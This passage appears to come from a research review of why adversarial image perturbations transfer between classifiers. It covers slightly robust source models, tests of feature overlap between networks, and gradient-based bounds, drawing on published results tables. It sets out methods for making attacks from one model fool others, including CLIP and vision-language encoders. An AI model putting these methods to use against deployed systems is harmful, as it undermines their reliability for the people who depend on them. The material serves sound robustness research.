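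The tissue images are an exception, because pretraining didn't increase transfer between models trained on them. It also made no difference to their accuracy, so the networks may have kept few of the ImageNet features, which would explain why transfer didn't increase. But it wouldn't explain why attacks between tissue models with the same architecture transferred less when both were pretrained (an AUC of 0.61) than when both started from random weights (0.41).

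## Why slightly robust source models transfer better

Adversarial training also changes which features a model relies on. A small amount of it makes a model a much better source, especially for targeted attacks, but the shared-feature explanation seems to predict the opposite. If attacks transfer through shared non-robust features, a model trained to rely on fewer of them should be a worse source. Ilyas and colleagues' control experiment seems to support that prediction, since new networks learned very little from small perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network.

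### Success at different training budgets

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with L2 training budgets from 0 to 5. They chose 1,000 images, one from each class, and gave each a different target class at random. The attack ran for 300 steps with an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, using momentum and randomly resizing the image at each step.

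The table gives the share of all 1,000 examples that each target model assigned to the chosen class. Cross-entropy is the usual loss. The logit loss, which Zhao and colleagues had recommended, directly raises the chosen class's score.

| Target model | Logit loss, training budget 0 | Logit, 0.1 | Logit, 1 | Cross-entropy, 0 | Cross-entropy, 0.1 | Cross-entropy, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 69.3% |
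| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 40.5% | 78.8% | 69.9% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% | 6.8% | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19.9% |

With the logit loss, success against convolutional networks peaked at a training budget of about 0.1, then fell and kept falling at budgets above 1. Success against transformers peaked at a larger budget, between 0.5 and 1. The gain on CLIP is the most surprising, because CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels.

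The position of the peak also depends on the loss. Springer and colleagues tested transfer to ten target models. With the logit loss, source models trained with a budget of 1 transferred better than those trained with 0.1 only to ViT and CLIP, but with cross-entropy they transferred better to eight of the ten. Both losses were tested on the same source models, so the models' features can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that cross-entropy's gradient shrinks as the source model becomes confident in the chosen class. A more robust source model is harder to make confident, which may keep the gradient large for longer. Some of the benefit of robustness with cross-entropy may therefore come from offsetting this weakness in the attack.

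Untargeted attacks gain less than targeted ones from a slightly robust source. Springer and colleagues' earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested both on CIFAR-10, using plain PGD with an L2 attack budget of 2. Untargeted attacks improved slightly at training budgets up to 1/8, peaking near 1/16, and then got worse. Targeted attacks barely worked from an ordinary source but succeeded far more often at a training budget of about 1/16. This difference makes sense if adversarial training increases the overlap in features, because an untargeted attack can succeed by moving only a few shared features, while a targeted one usually has to move more of them in a specific direction.

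Adversarially trained target models behave differently. When Springer and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks trained with an L2 budget of 3, adversarial examples from ordinary source models did not transfer, even though the perturbations were larger than those used in the targets' training. Attacks succeeded substantially more often as the source model became more robust.

### How small the useful training budgets are

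The puzzle partly comes from using "robust" without naming a perturbation size. An L2 perturbation of 0.1, the training budget, changes each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet image by about 0.07 of a brightness level if spread evenly. An L∞ perturbation of 16 levels, the attack budget, can have an L2 length of about 24, some 240 times as large. Adversarial training at 0.1 therefore discourages only features that an extremely small change can reverse. The remaining features are robust at the training budget, but many can still be non-robust at the attack budget.

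This explains why a slightly robust model can still be a useful source, but not why it is better than an ordinary one. Springer and colleagues propose that the features ordinary networks rely on overlap only a little from one network to another, whereas a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. On this account, a little adversarial training removes features peculiar to the source. Too much training also removes features that the target models still use, so an attack on the source no longer changes those features.

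### A worked example

A linear example shows how losing features can make a source better. Suppose the target model adds up 100 features with equal weights, and the source model does the same with 100 features of its own, 50 of which are also in the target. Each feature is a separate input number. An L2 attack with budget b on a source that uses n features moves each of them by b/√n, because n changes of this size have a combined length of b. If the target shares k of these features, its score falls by

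k · b/√n.

| Source model | Features used (n) | Shared with target (k) | Fall in target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 50 | 5b |
| Slightly robust | 50 | 50 | 7.1b |
| More robust | 25 | 25 | 5b |
| Very robust | 5 | 5 | 2.2b |

The attack on the ordinary source model makes half its changes to features that the target ignores. Once the source has dropped those features, the attack can move each shared feature further. The source can then lose half of the shared features before its adversarial examples transfer no better than the ordinary model's.

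The result depends on the assumption that adversarial training removes the source's idiosyncratic features first. If it removed features at random, a source with 50 left would share about 25 with the target and lower the target's score by only 3.5b. Transfer would then get worse from the start, with no peak.

By the same formula, transfer to a very robust target keeps improving as the source becomes more robust. Suppose the target uses only the five features in the last row. The ordinary source then lowers the target's score by 0.5b, the slightly robust source by 0.7b and the very robust one by 2.2b. Springer and colleagues found this pattern with adversarially trained targets.

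The L∞ budget in their ImageNet attacks complicates this argument. If each feature were a separate number, moving the unshared features wouldn't limit how far the attack could move the shared ones, so dropping the unshared features wouldn't improve transfer. But image features usually depend on many pixels, and several features can depend on the same pixel. An attacker may need to raise a pixel's value to change one feature and lower it to change another. If the features are unrelated patterns spread over the whole image, the target's score again falls roughly in proportion to k/√n.

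### Does adversarial training remove the right features first?

Adversarial training penalises fragile features, and its objective doesn't include other models. The assumption that slight robustness makes a source model rely more on widely shared features therefore holds only if the most fragile features also tend to be the least widely shared.

In their earlier paper, Springer and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger patterns that people can recognise. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, is a small part of a dog's appearance. Many such details could predict "dog" equally well, so two ordinary networks may learn different ones. A network that can't rely on the most fragile details has to use larger patterns, and there may be fewer of those.

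This suggests that robustness also helps in a second way, because an attack that changes a large pattern also changes many of the details within it. An attack on the slightly robust source would then change features that an ordinary source had never learned. In the linear example, an attack on a source that had replaced its 50 private features with the target's other 50 would lower the target's score by 10b, compared with 7.1b if the source had only dropped them.

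Crawford and colleagues' results raise some doubt about whether adversarial training removes a network's private weaknesses before it changes the shared features. At an L∞ attack budget of 8, bugs (attacks that hardly affect retrained copies of the network) were far more common in their adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one, so adversarial training doesn't remove all the private weaknesses first. But moving useful features in the adversarially trained network also takes larger perturbations, so a fairer test would count bugs in a series of slightly robust networks, using attacks strong enough to move useful features in each.

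The transfer results can't confirm the assumption by themselves, because the assumption is supposed to explain the rise in transfer. Springer and colleagues also compared the models' representation layers, and their similarity rose and fell with the training budget much as transfer did. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, reproduced the rise and fall in transfer on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes, but attribute it instead to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity.

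### Recent studies that find an advantage

*Defense That Attacks*, published in December 2025, tested the advantage of adversarially trained sources across more architectures. It used four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The L∞ training budget was 2 on the 0–255 scale. The untargeted attack had a budget of 16 and combined gradients from copies of the image at different brightness levels. These are the target models' average accuracies on 2,000 images, so a lower number means stronger transfer:

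| Source model | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained sources did only modestly better against ordinary targets, as in the earlier untargeted results, but far better against adversarially trained ones. The paper concludes that robust models are especially vulnerable to attacks from one another. However, the adversarially trained targets were less accurate to begin with, and attacks from robust sources cut accuracy by almost the same amount in both groups of targets, about 51 and 52 percentage points. The adversarially trained targets still lost a larger share of their starting accuracy (80%, compared with 66%).

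For 27 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target, the adversarially trained version of the source produced the stronger attack. Four of the five exceptions involved related designs, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201. The ordinary DenseNet-121 cut DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while the adversarially trained one cut it to 12.0%. The linear example predicts this if related networks also share the fragile features that other networks lack. A source that shares all 100 features with the target lowers the target's score by 10b, but by only 7.1b if it drops 50 of them.

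*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a more uneven benefit for targeted attacks. Its slightly robust ResNet-50 had an L2 training budget of only 0.01, and the L∞ attack budget was again 16. With the logit loss, switching from an ordinary ResNet-50 to the slightly robust one raised average success over four target models from 38.6% to 46.0%. Success on Inception-v3 rose from 9.1% to 26.1%, but success on VGG16 fell from 61.9% to 55.9%. Success on VGG16 also fell with four of the other five attacks tested. With the strongest of the six attacks, average success rose only four percentage points, from 60.9% to 64.9%.

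The fall on VGG16 contrasts with Springer and colleagues' large gain at a training budget of 0.1. A budget of 0.01 may be too small to bring the full benefit. The ordinary sources also had very different success rates on VGG16 in the two studies, 40.0% in one and 61.9% in the other. The attacks were similar, but the images and the version of VGG16 differed. A gain or loss of a few points between two particular networks is therefore weak evidence about robustness.

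### Strongly defended sources

A much larger study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ordinary targets. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine untargeted attacks across 181 models. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by how well they withstand attacks. The L∞ attack budget was 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. For each dataset, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model as sources. The table gives error rates averaged over the nine attacks, counting images that the targets already misclassified:

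| Source model | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Median defended | 26.8% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 32.6% |

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an attacker does best with a defended source model against a defended target and an undefended source against an undefended target. Matching the source to the target helped some attacks much more than others. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, one attack raised the error rate by 3.4 percentage points with undefended sources and by 17.2 with the median defended source.

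Fenaux and colleagues' results on defended targets agree with both Springer and colleagues and *Defense That Attacks*. Their results on ordinary targets disagree, because defended sources did much worse there. Most of their sources were built to withstand fairly strong attacks, so they may be well past the level of robustness at which transfer peaks. The study is therefore consistent with the claim that a little robustness helps, but it is evidence against a general rule that robust models make better sources.

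LGV, one of the attacks in the study, continues to train the source model at a high learning rate before computing the perturbations, and this extra training takes no account of any earlier adversarial training. When LGV started from the most robust CIFAR-10 model, undefended targets misclassified 95.5% of the images, nearly as many as when it started from an undefended source (98.4%). Against defended targets, the error rate was only 16.1%, whereas several other attacks on the same source reached more than 25%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training makes the source less robust. If so, it may have restored features that ordinary networks use and the defended source had lost, which would explain why the perturbations transferred well to undefended targets but poorly to defended ones.

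They also tested whether a defended source's robustness correlates with its transfer to other defended models. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking and attacked the other defended models with all nine attacks. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that the source's robustness matters little. But with only ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. It would also tend to miss a relationship in which transfer rises with robustness and then falls.

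### The attack budget changes the answer

*Defense That Attacks*, Zeng and colleagues, and Springer and colleagues in their ImageNet experiments all used an L∞ attack budget of 16, whereas Fenaux and colleagues used 4 or 8. Experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues show how much this can matter. They tested systems that answer questions about images, using the same language model each time but changing the image encoder, the part that processes the picture. They computed untargeted attacks on FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP's encoder, and tried them on the ordinary CLIP encoder:

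| Attack | Wrong answers, L∞ attack budget 4 | Wrong answers, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
| On FARE, tested on FARE | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| On FARE, tested on CLIP | 2.2% | 31.0% |
| On CLIP, tested on CLIP | 35.0% | 39.6% |

These rates are for 500 questions that every system answered correctly before the attack. CLIP was almost as vulnerable to direct attacks at the smaller budget as at the larger one, but attacks made on FARE transferred well to CLIP only at the larger budget. FARE's own resistance to attack doesn't fully explain this, because the success rate on CLIP was 16% of the rate on FARE at the smaller budget and 90% at the larger one.

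The worked example can produce the same pattern. Suppose the target model's clean score is 15. With b = 4, an attack on the ordinary source lowers the score by 20, which is enough to cause a mistake. An attack on the very robust source lowers it by only about 9, so it fails. With b = 16, the same attacks lower the score by 80 and about 36, so both succeed. A very robust source can therefore seem ineffective at a small attack budget even though it works at a larger one.

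However, each fall in score in the example is proportional to the attack budget b, so a source that is worse at one budget is worse at every budget. If researchers found that the order reversed at a different budget with the same source and target models, they would need to extend the explanation. Fragile features might saturate, so that once an attack has fully reversed them, a larger change has no further effect. The attacker could then gain more by moving sturdier features.

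Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report that plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer, with an attack budget of 16, fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50. Robustness may not explain the whole gap, because the two sources have different architectures and one of the four targets was an ordinary Swin-B. At a budget of 4, attacks generated on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. None of these recent studies varied the training budget in small steps, so they don't show which training budget is best for each attack budget.

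### Are the shared features still hidden ones?

Large attack budgets also make it less clear what kind of feature transfers. Zeng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on their slightly robust ResNet-50, starting from a plain grey image, to find perturbations that would push any photograph towards a chosen class. When the contrast was increased, recognisable objects were visible in the perturbations, including a large chickadee for the class "chickadee".

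The success of slightly robust source models is compatible with the shared-feature explanation, because a pattern that people can recognise may still be non-robust at a large attack budget. But it is weaker evidence that models share patterns people can't see, since some of the transfer may come from faint versions of the birds and other objects that people also use to recognise the class.

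## Whether robust models share more features than standard ones

The feature-based explanation of slightly robust source models assumes that a little adversarial training makes a network's features more like those of other networks. Researchers have tried to test this without relying on transfer rates by measuring the overlap between networks' features. They have mostly constructed images that produce the same internal response in one network and checked whether those images also do so in another.

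### Rebuilding images from one network's features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* adapts the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images. For the CIFAR-10 test images, it works as follows:

1. Choose a goal image, say a cat, and record the first network's representation of it.
2. Choose another test image at random as the start image, say a truck.
3. Change the truck by gradient descent for 400 steps, bringing the first network's representation of it as close as possible to that of the cat. There is no limit on the size of the change.
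4. Label the result "cat" and ask a second network to classify it.

In symbols, step 3 starts from the truck and looks for the image z that minimises

‖ r(z) − r(cat) ‖,

where r is the output of the first network's representation layer. The start image is random, so its own contents don't predict the label. Only the features that the first network uses should be informative, and a second network that classifies the rebuilt images well must use similar ones.

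The table gives the accuracy of two second networks, one ordinary and one with an L2 training budget of 1/2. Guessing would give 10%.

| Training budget of the first network | Ordinary second network | Robust second network |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| 0 | 58.3% | 9.9% |
| 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% |
| 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% |
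| 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classified images rebuilt from a slightly robust network much better than images rebuilt from another ordinary network. The paper takes this as evidence that robust features are more universal. It attributes the drop in accuracy at larger budgets to the robust network losing features that the ResNet-50 still uses.

Part of that fall has a simpler cause. Rebuilt images contain only what the first network extracted, so the second is unlikely to classify them better than the first classifies ordinary photographs. The robust network scored 86.5% both on the original photographs and on images rebuilt at its own training budget, presumably because it was used to rebuild them. The ordinary network's 69.2% is 80% of that 86.5% ceiling, while its 58.3% on images from another ordinary network is only 62% of a ceiling of about 94%.

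The rise at small budgets is harder to interpret. A tiny change to the start image can shift an ordinary network's representation, so an image rebuilt from that representation still looks like the start image. The second network then receives a nearly intact truck with faint cat features added. A more robust first network forces larger changes, which remove more of the truck. The second network might therefore do better because the cat features are stronger, even if it shares no more features with the first. Comparing rebuilt images that differ from their start images by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

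The smallest training budget in the experiment, 1/256, makes this a serious concern. The ordinary network's accuracy was already 77.3% at that budget, although a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each number in a CIFAR-10 image by about a fiftieth of a brightness level. Such a small budget may make a network respond more smoothly without much change in the features it learns.

This evidence is also somewhat circular. When the first network is a standard one, rebuilding an image is almost the same as running a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the 58.3% is close to a targeted transfer rate and can't serve as independent evidence that shared features cause transfer.

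The test is asymmetric. The robust network scored no better than chance on images rebuilt from the ordinary one, probably because it classified them by the start image, which belongs to the labelled class one time in ten. On ImageNet-9, a set of small ImageNet photographs in nine classes, a robust network scored 41.9% on such images, but classifying them by the start image could explain most of that score. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in this set, so if the test images keep those proportions, a random start image shares the goal image's class about 37% of the time.

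### Brittle parts of robust patterns

The same paper distinguishes three kinds of pattern that a network's features may respond to:

- Robust patterns, which people can usually recognise, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- Brittle patterns that are entangled with robust ones, as a cat's whiskers are with the whole cat.
- Brittle artefacts, which predict the label in the dataset but have nothing to do with the robust patterns.

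To see whether networks learn entangled patterns, the researchers trained them on relabelled adversarial datasets, in which mainly brittle features predict the label. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from robust models. If the brittle features were all artefacts, rebuilding the images would remove them, and the networks should do no better than chance.

When each image was perturbed towards all ten classes in turn, the network correctly classified 23.4% of the images rebuilt at a training budget of 0.5 and 21.4% of those rebuilt at a budget of 1. These budgets give the fairest test because the relabelled dataset used perturbations with an L2 length of 0.5, and the supposedly robust features from smaller training budgets could still be fragile under perturbations of that size.

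To control for leaked robust information, the researchers repeated the test with the next class as the label. Accuracy should then fall below 10% unless brittle and robust patterns overlap. The measured accuracies were 14.3% and 13.2%, only slightly above chance but in the direction expected if the patterns are entangled.

The first network scored 46.8% on ordinary test images, or 36.8 percentage points above chance. About a third of that margin remained on the rebuilt images. The rest may have come from artefacts or from small details that the robust model didn't retain. The experiment therefore shows that entangled patterns exist, but not that artefacts are rare.

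On this account, some non-robust features are details of things people can see, rather than separate signals that they can't. These details look meaningless only because an attack changes them in isolation. A robust network that needs to see the whole cat to recognize it would ignore a change to the whiskers alone, but an image rebuilt from that network would still include the whiskers. This would produce the asymmetry between robust and ordinary networks.

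### Matching representations under an attack budget

In their later paper, Springer and colleagues used a similar test with a limit on the size of the change. They chose 10 goal images and 990 start images from ImageNet, all from different classes. For every pair, they perturbed the start image within an L∞ budget of 16, on the 0–255 scale, to bring the source model's representation of it close to that of the goal image. They then computed the cosine similarity between a target model's representations of the perturbed image and the goal image, which is 1 when the representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

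These are averages over all 9,900 pairs, with ResNet-50s as source models:

| Target model | Training budget 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
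| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

For most target models, the match peaks roughly where targeted transfer does. The researchers asked whether a successful attack changes many of the target model's features or only a few especially vulnerable ones. They conclude that attacks from ordinary source models depend on a slight overlap, or on a few vulnerable features.

If ordinary networks really share so little, that casts doubt on the second premise of the shared-feature explanation, that separately trained models learn largely the same non-robust features. But the cosines alone can't establish that the networks share little. They have to be compared with the similarity between the goal image and the unperturbed start image, because many networks have representation layers whose values are never negative, so even unrelated images can have a fairly high cosine.

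If the baseline for Xception were 0.40, the ordinary source would have raised the similarity by 0.06 and the slightly robust one by 0.19, about three times as much. If the baseline were 0.10, the gains would be 0.36 and 0.49, and the ordinary source would look nearly as good. The baseline is the same for every source model on a given target, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does affect whether an ordinary source appears to move few of the target's features or many.

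CLIP's cosine of 0.529 with an ordinary source is higher than Xception's, yet targeted attacks from that source almost never worked on CLIP. On CIFAR-10, CLIP's cosine fell only from 0.768 to 0.755 as the source's training budget rose from 0 to 1. CLIP probably represents all these images in similar directions, whatever the attack does.

The conclusion is safer for ViT. The average cosine between randomly chosen images can hardly be negative, since for independent draws it equals the squared length of their average unit vector. The ordinary source therefore raised ViT's similarity by at most about 0.07. An upper reference value would also help, such as the cosine between two different photographs of the same class.

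The attack budget also affects the right-hand side of the table. A perturbation of 16 levels may be too small to reproduce the goal image's representation even in a very robust source model. If so, a poor match in the target model is only weak evidence about shared features. Reporting the match in the source model as well would let readers correct for this.

A little robustness raised cosine similarity much less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Xception's rose from 0.609 to a peak of 0.667, and VGG16's from 0.736 to 0.749. The gain in the rebuilt-image test on CIFAR-10 was 25 percentage points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is consistent with the suspicion that larger changes to the images caused some of that gain.

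### Why ordinary photographs overstate similarity

Comparing two networks' responses to unperturbed photographs would not require attacks. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same pairs of images have similar representations in both networks. CKA ignores rotations of the representation, which is sensible because *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function with representations that point in different directions.

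However, CKA can overstate the similarity of two networks when their features occur together in photographs. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects their tails. Most photographs with one contain the other, so the networks respond alike and get a high score despite using different features. Rebuilding a cat from the second network, starting with an image of a toucan, distinguishes them. The result is a toucan with a cat's tail, which the ear detector does not respond to.

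In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) applied this method to networks with different architectures. The average CKA between nine architectures was 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but much lower on rebuilt images, where it rose as the networks became more robust. They propose that robust training pushes networks of any architecture towards a universal set of features. They also found that robust networks' features overlap asymmetrically with those of ordinary networks, as in the earlier rebuilt-image test. Springer and Kenyon worked on both studies, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

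Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed nearly the same test separately. They started from random pixels instead of a photograph, so no second object competes with the rebuilt features. Their score is the CKA between the second network's representations of the original images and of the rebuilt ones. The networks below are CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with different random starting weights:

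| First network | Second network | CKA on ordinary images | Score on rebuilt images | Same predicted class on rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 0.536 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 0.536 | 0.41 | 14% |

Two ordinary networks look almost identical on ordinary images, but on rebuilt images they predict the same class at most about half the time. Two robust networks remain similar on both kinds of image. So the competing start image can't fully explain why ordinary networks do badly on each other's rebuilt images, though an image that began as random pixels is also far from anything the networks saw in training.

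The third row is most relevant to transfer, because a robust source model usually attacks an ordinary target. Its score is slightly lower than the score between two ordinary networks. Robust networks can therefore closely resemble one another without being more similar to ordinary networks than ordinary networks are to each other. The first rebuilt-image test gave a similar result. The ordinary network scored 56.3% on images from a robust network with a training budget of 1, and 58.3% on images from another ordinary network. Slight robustness seems to be what helps a source model, and convergence among strongly robust models is a separate matter.

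Even that convergence holds only on average. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that matched the originals in the first network but differed as much as possible in the second, the score fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the pair of robust networks. An adversary can apparently find changes that affect one robust network but leave the other's representation almost unchanged.

### Robust models that disagree

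Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that robust networks don't make the same predictions, although one might expect them to if they learn universal features. The researchers compared up to seven convolutional architectures on each of three datasets, pairing only networks with the same training budget. As the training budget rose, the networks agreed more often on rebuilt images but less often on ordinary ones.

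Some of the fall in agreement comes from lower accuracy. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3 cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.8% to 62.8%. If two networks made their mistakes independently, both would be right on about 57% of images at the first accuracy and 39% at the second. Klabunde and colleagues show that the robust networks could have agreed considerably more despite their lower accuracy, but they also report that agreement rose relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allow. The result is good evidence that robust networks don't behave identically, but weaker evidence that they become less alike.

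They then compared the representations using CKA and three other measures, in case CKA was misleading. On the full ImageNet dataset, similarity on ordinary images rose with robustness by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant relationship. On rebuilt images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. The claim that robust networks use more similar features is therefore better supported than the claim that they represent ordinary images more similarly.

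The disagreement seems to arise in the final layer. When the researchers replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more often than even ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included ResNet-18. They did so even though the new layers made them less accurate and somewhat less robust. Robust networks may therefore have similar features available but weigh them differently. This bears on the fourth premise, about how models use the features they share.

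In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) also show how much the weighting matters. They joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another with a simple trained connection. Combinations of robust and ordinary networks classified clean images well wherever they were joined, but mostly lost their robustness. Even a single robust network became much less robust, though more accurate, when they inserted such a connection and trained the connection for clean accuracy. Two representations can therefore be interchangeable for ordinary classification but differ in how attacks affect them. A robust network's features can also support a fragile classifier, depending on how later layers combine them.

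Some evidence for universal features comes from comparing clean and attacked images within one network, not from comparing features across networks. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found that adversarial training made a network's representations of the two kinds of image much more alike, whether or not the network had learned from labels. They describe this as convergence towards a universal set of features, but robust networks could all show this similarity even if their features were entirely different.

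### The second premise after these tests

For ordinary networks, the claim that separately trained models learn "largely the same" non-robust features looks too strong. Two ResNet-50s with different starting weights share enough features for one to correctly classify 58.3% of the images rebuilt from the other. That is far above chance but far below what you would expect from their similarity on ordinary photographs. Networks with different architectures probably share fewer features.

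A weaker premise would be that ordinary networks share some non-robust features, and that a slightly robust network's features overlap more with theirs. Partial overlap can be enough for transfer if it exceeds the threshold in the linear example.

Universality among strongly robust networks supports this weaker premise only indirectly, because the premise concerns features that an attack can reverse. Some of the universal features may be reversible, since an L∞ perturbation of 16 levels on an ImageNet image can have an L2 norm about eight times the training budget of 3 used for the most robust networks in the 2025 study. But similarity scores don't show which features such an attack reverses.

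The rebuilt-image tests also resemble the attacks they are supposed to explain, since they use the first network's gradients to change an image. A more independent test would cover parts of ordinary photographs. Researchers could hide the ears in some pictures of cats and the whiskers in others, record how much each network's score for "cat" falls, and use the results to predict which pairs of networks adversarial examples should transfer between. This method would miss patterns too fine or too spread out to cover, but a successful prediction would support the premise without using an attack to measure the overlap in features.

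## Gradient similarity and smoothness as a rival explanation

Several researchers have tried to explain transfer from gradients alone, because features are hard to measure, while gradients can be computed from the models' weights. On their account, an attack transfers if the target model's loss rises in roughly the same direction as the source model's (gradient similarity) and if the source model's gradient changes little over the distance the attack covers (smoothness).

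### From gradients to transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, started from a linear approximation of the loss. Let g_F be the source model's loss gradient at the original image and g_G the target's. An L2 attack on the source moves the image by ε in the direction of g_F, which raises the target's loss by about

ε · ‖g_G‖ · cos(g_F, g_G).

A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε · ‖g_G‖, and a transferred attack achieves a fraction of that increase equal to the cosine between the two models' gradients. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16, so a small transferred attack should have about 14% of the effect of a direct one. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.018.

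The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, so attacks from any source model work better against a target whose loss is steep. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the source model's loss at a given point varies when they retrain the model on a different sample. An attack may climb a peak in the loss that exists in only one trained copy, and it will fail on the others. Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs fit this description because they sit in sharp dips or peaks of one network's loss.

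To test these ideas, Demontis and colleagues trained source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s. They attacked five kinds of source model, including linear classifiers and small neural networks, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Attacks from the strongly regularised sources transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. The cosine between the source and target gradients correlated with how close a transferred attack's error rate came to that of a direct attack. They found similar results for detectors of Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

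These results aren't evidence against the shared-features explanation. A weakly regularised model fits more of the accidental patterns in its own training sample, which another model is unlikely to learn. So the variability of the loss across training samples may largely measure what separately trained models don't share.

### A lower bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, added smoothness to the theory by proving limits on how often attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues adapted their lower bound. They measure smoothness using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input numbers. Its largest eigenvalue, σ, is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, so a smoother model has a smaller σ. For a source F and a target G, the bound is

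Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S).

- Pr(transfer) is the share of all images that both models classify correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.
- α is the largest share of attacks that fail on the source.
- γ_F and γ_G are the two models' error rates on clean images.
- ε is the attack budget in the L2 norm.
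- S is the lowest gradient similarity on any image in the data distribution.

The other two terms contain the curvature:

c_F = min over the data of [ min over y′ ≠ y of ℓ_F(x + δ, y′) − ℓ_F(x, y) − σ_F ε²/2 ] / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, y)‖

c_G = max over the data of [ min over y′ ≠ y of ℓ_G(x + δ, y′) − ℓ_G(x, y) + σ_G ε²/2 ] / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, y)‖

Here ℓ_F and ℓ_G are the losses, and σ_F and σ_G are each model's largest curvature over the data. The terms c_F and c_G are distances. Any attack that fools the source must move the image at least c_F along the source's gradient, and moving it c_G along the target's gradient is enough to fool the target.

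Two unit vectors with cosine similarity S are √(2 − 2S) apart. An attack that moves the image c_F along the source's gradient therefore moves it at least c_F − ε√(2 − 2S) along the target's. If this lower bound is at least c_G, the target makes a mistake too. The bound is higher when the source is smoother, because c_F is then larger, and when the two gradients are more similar.

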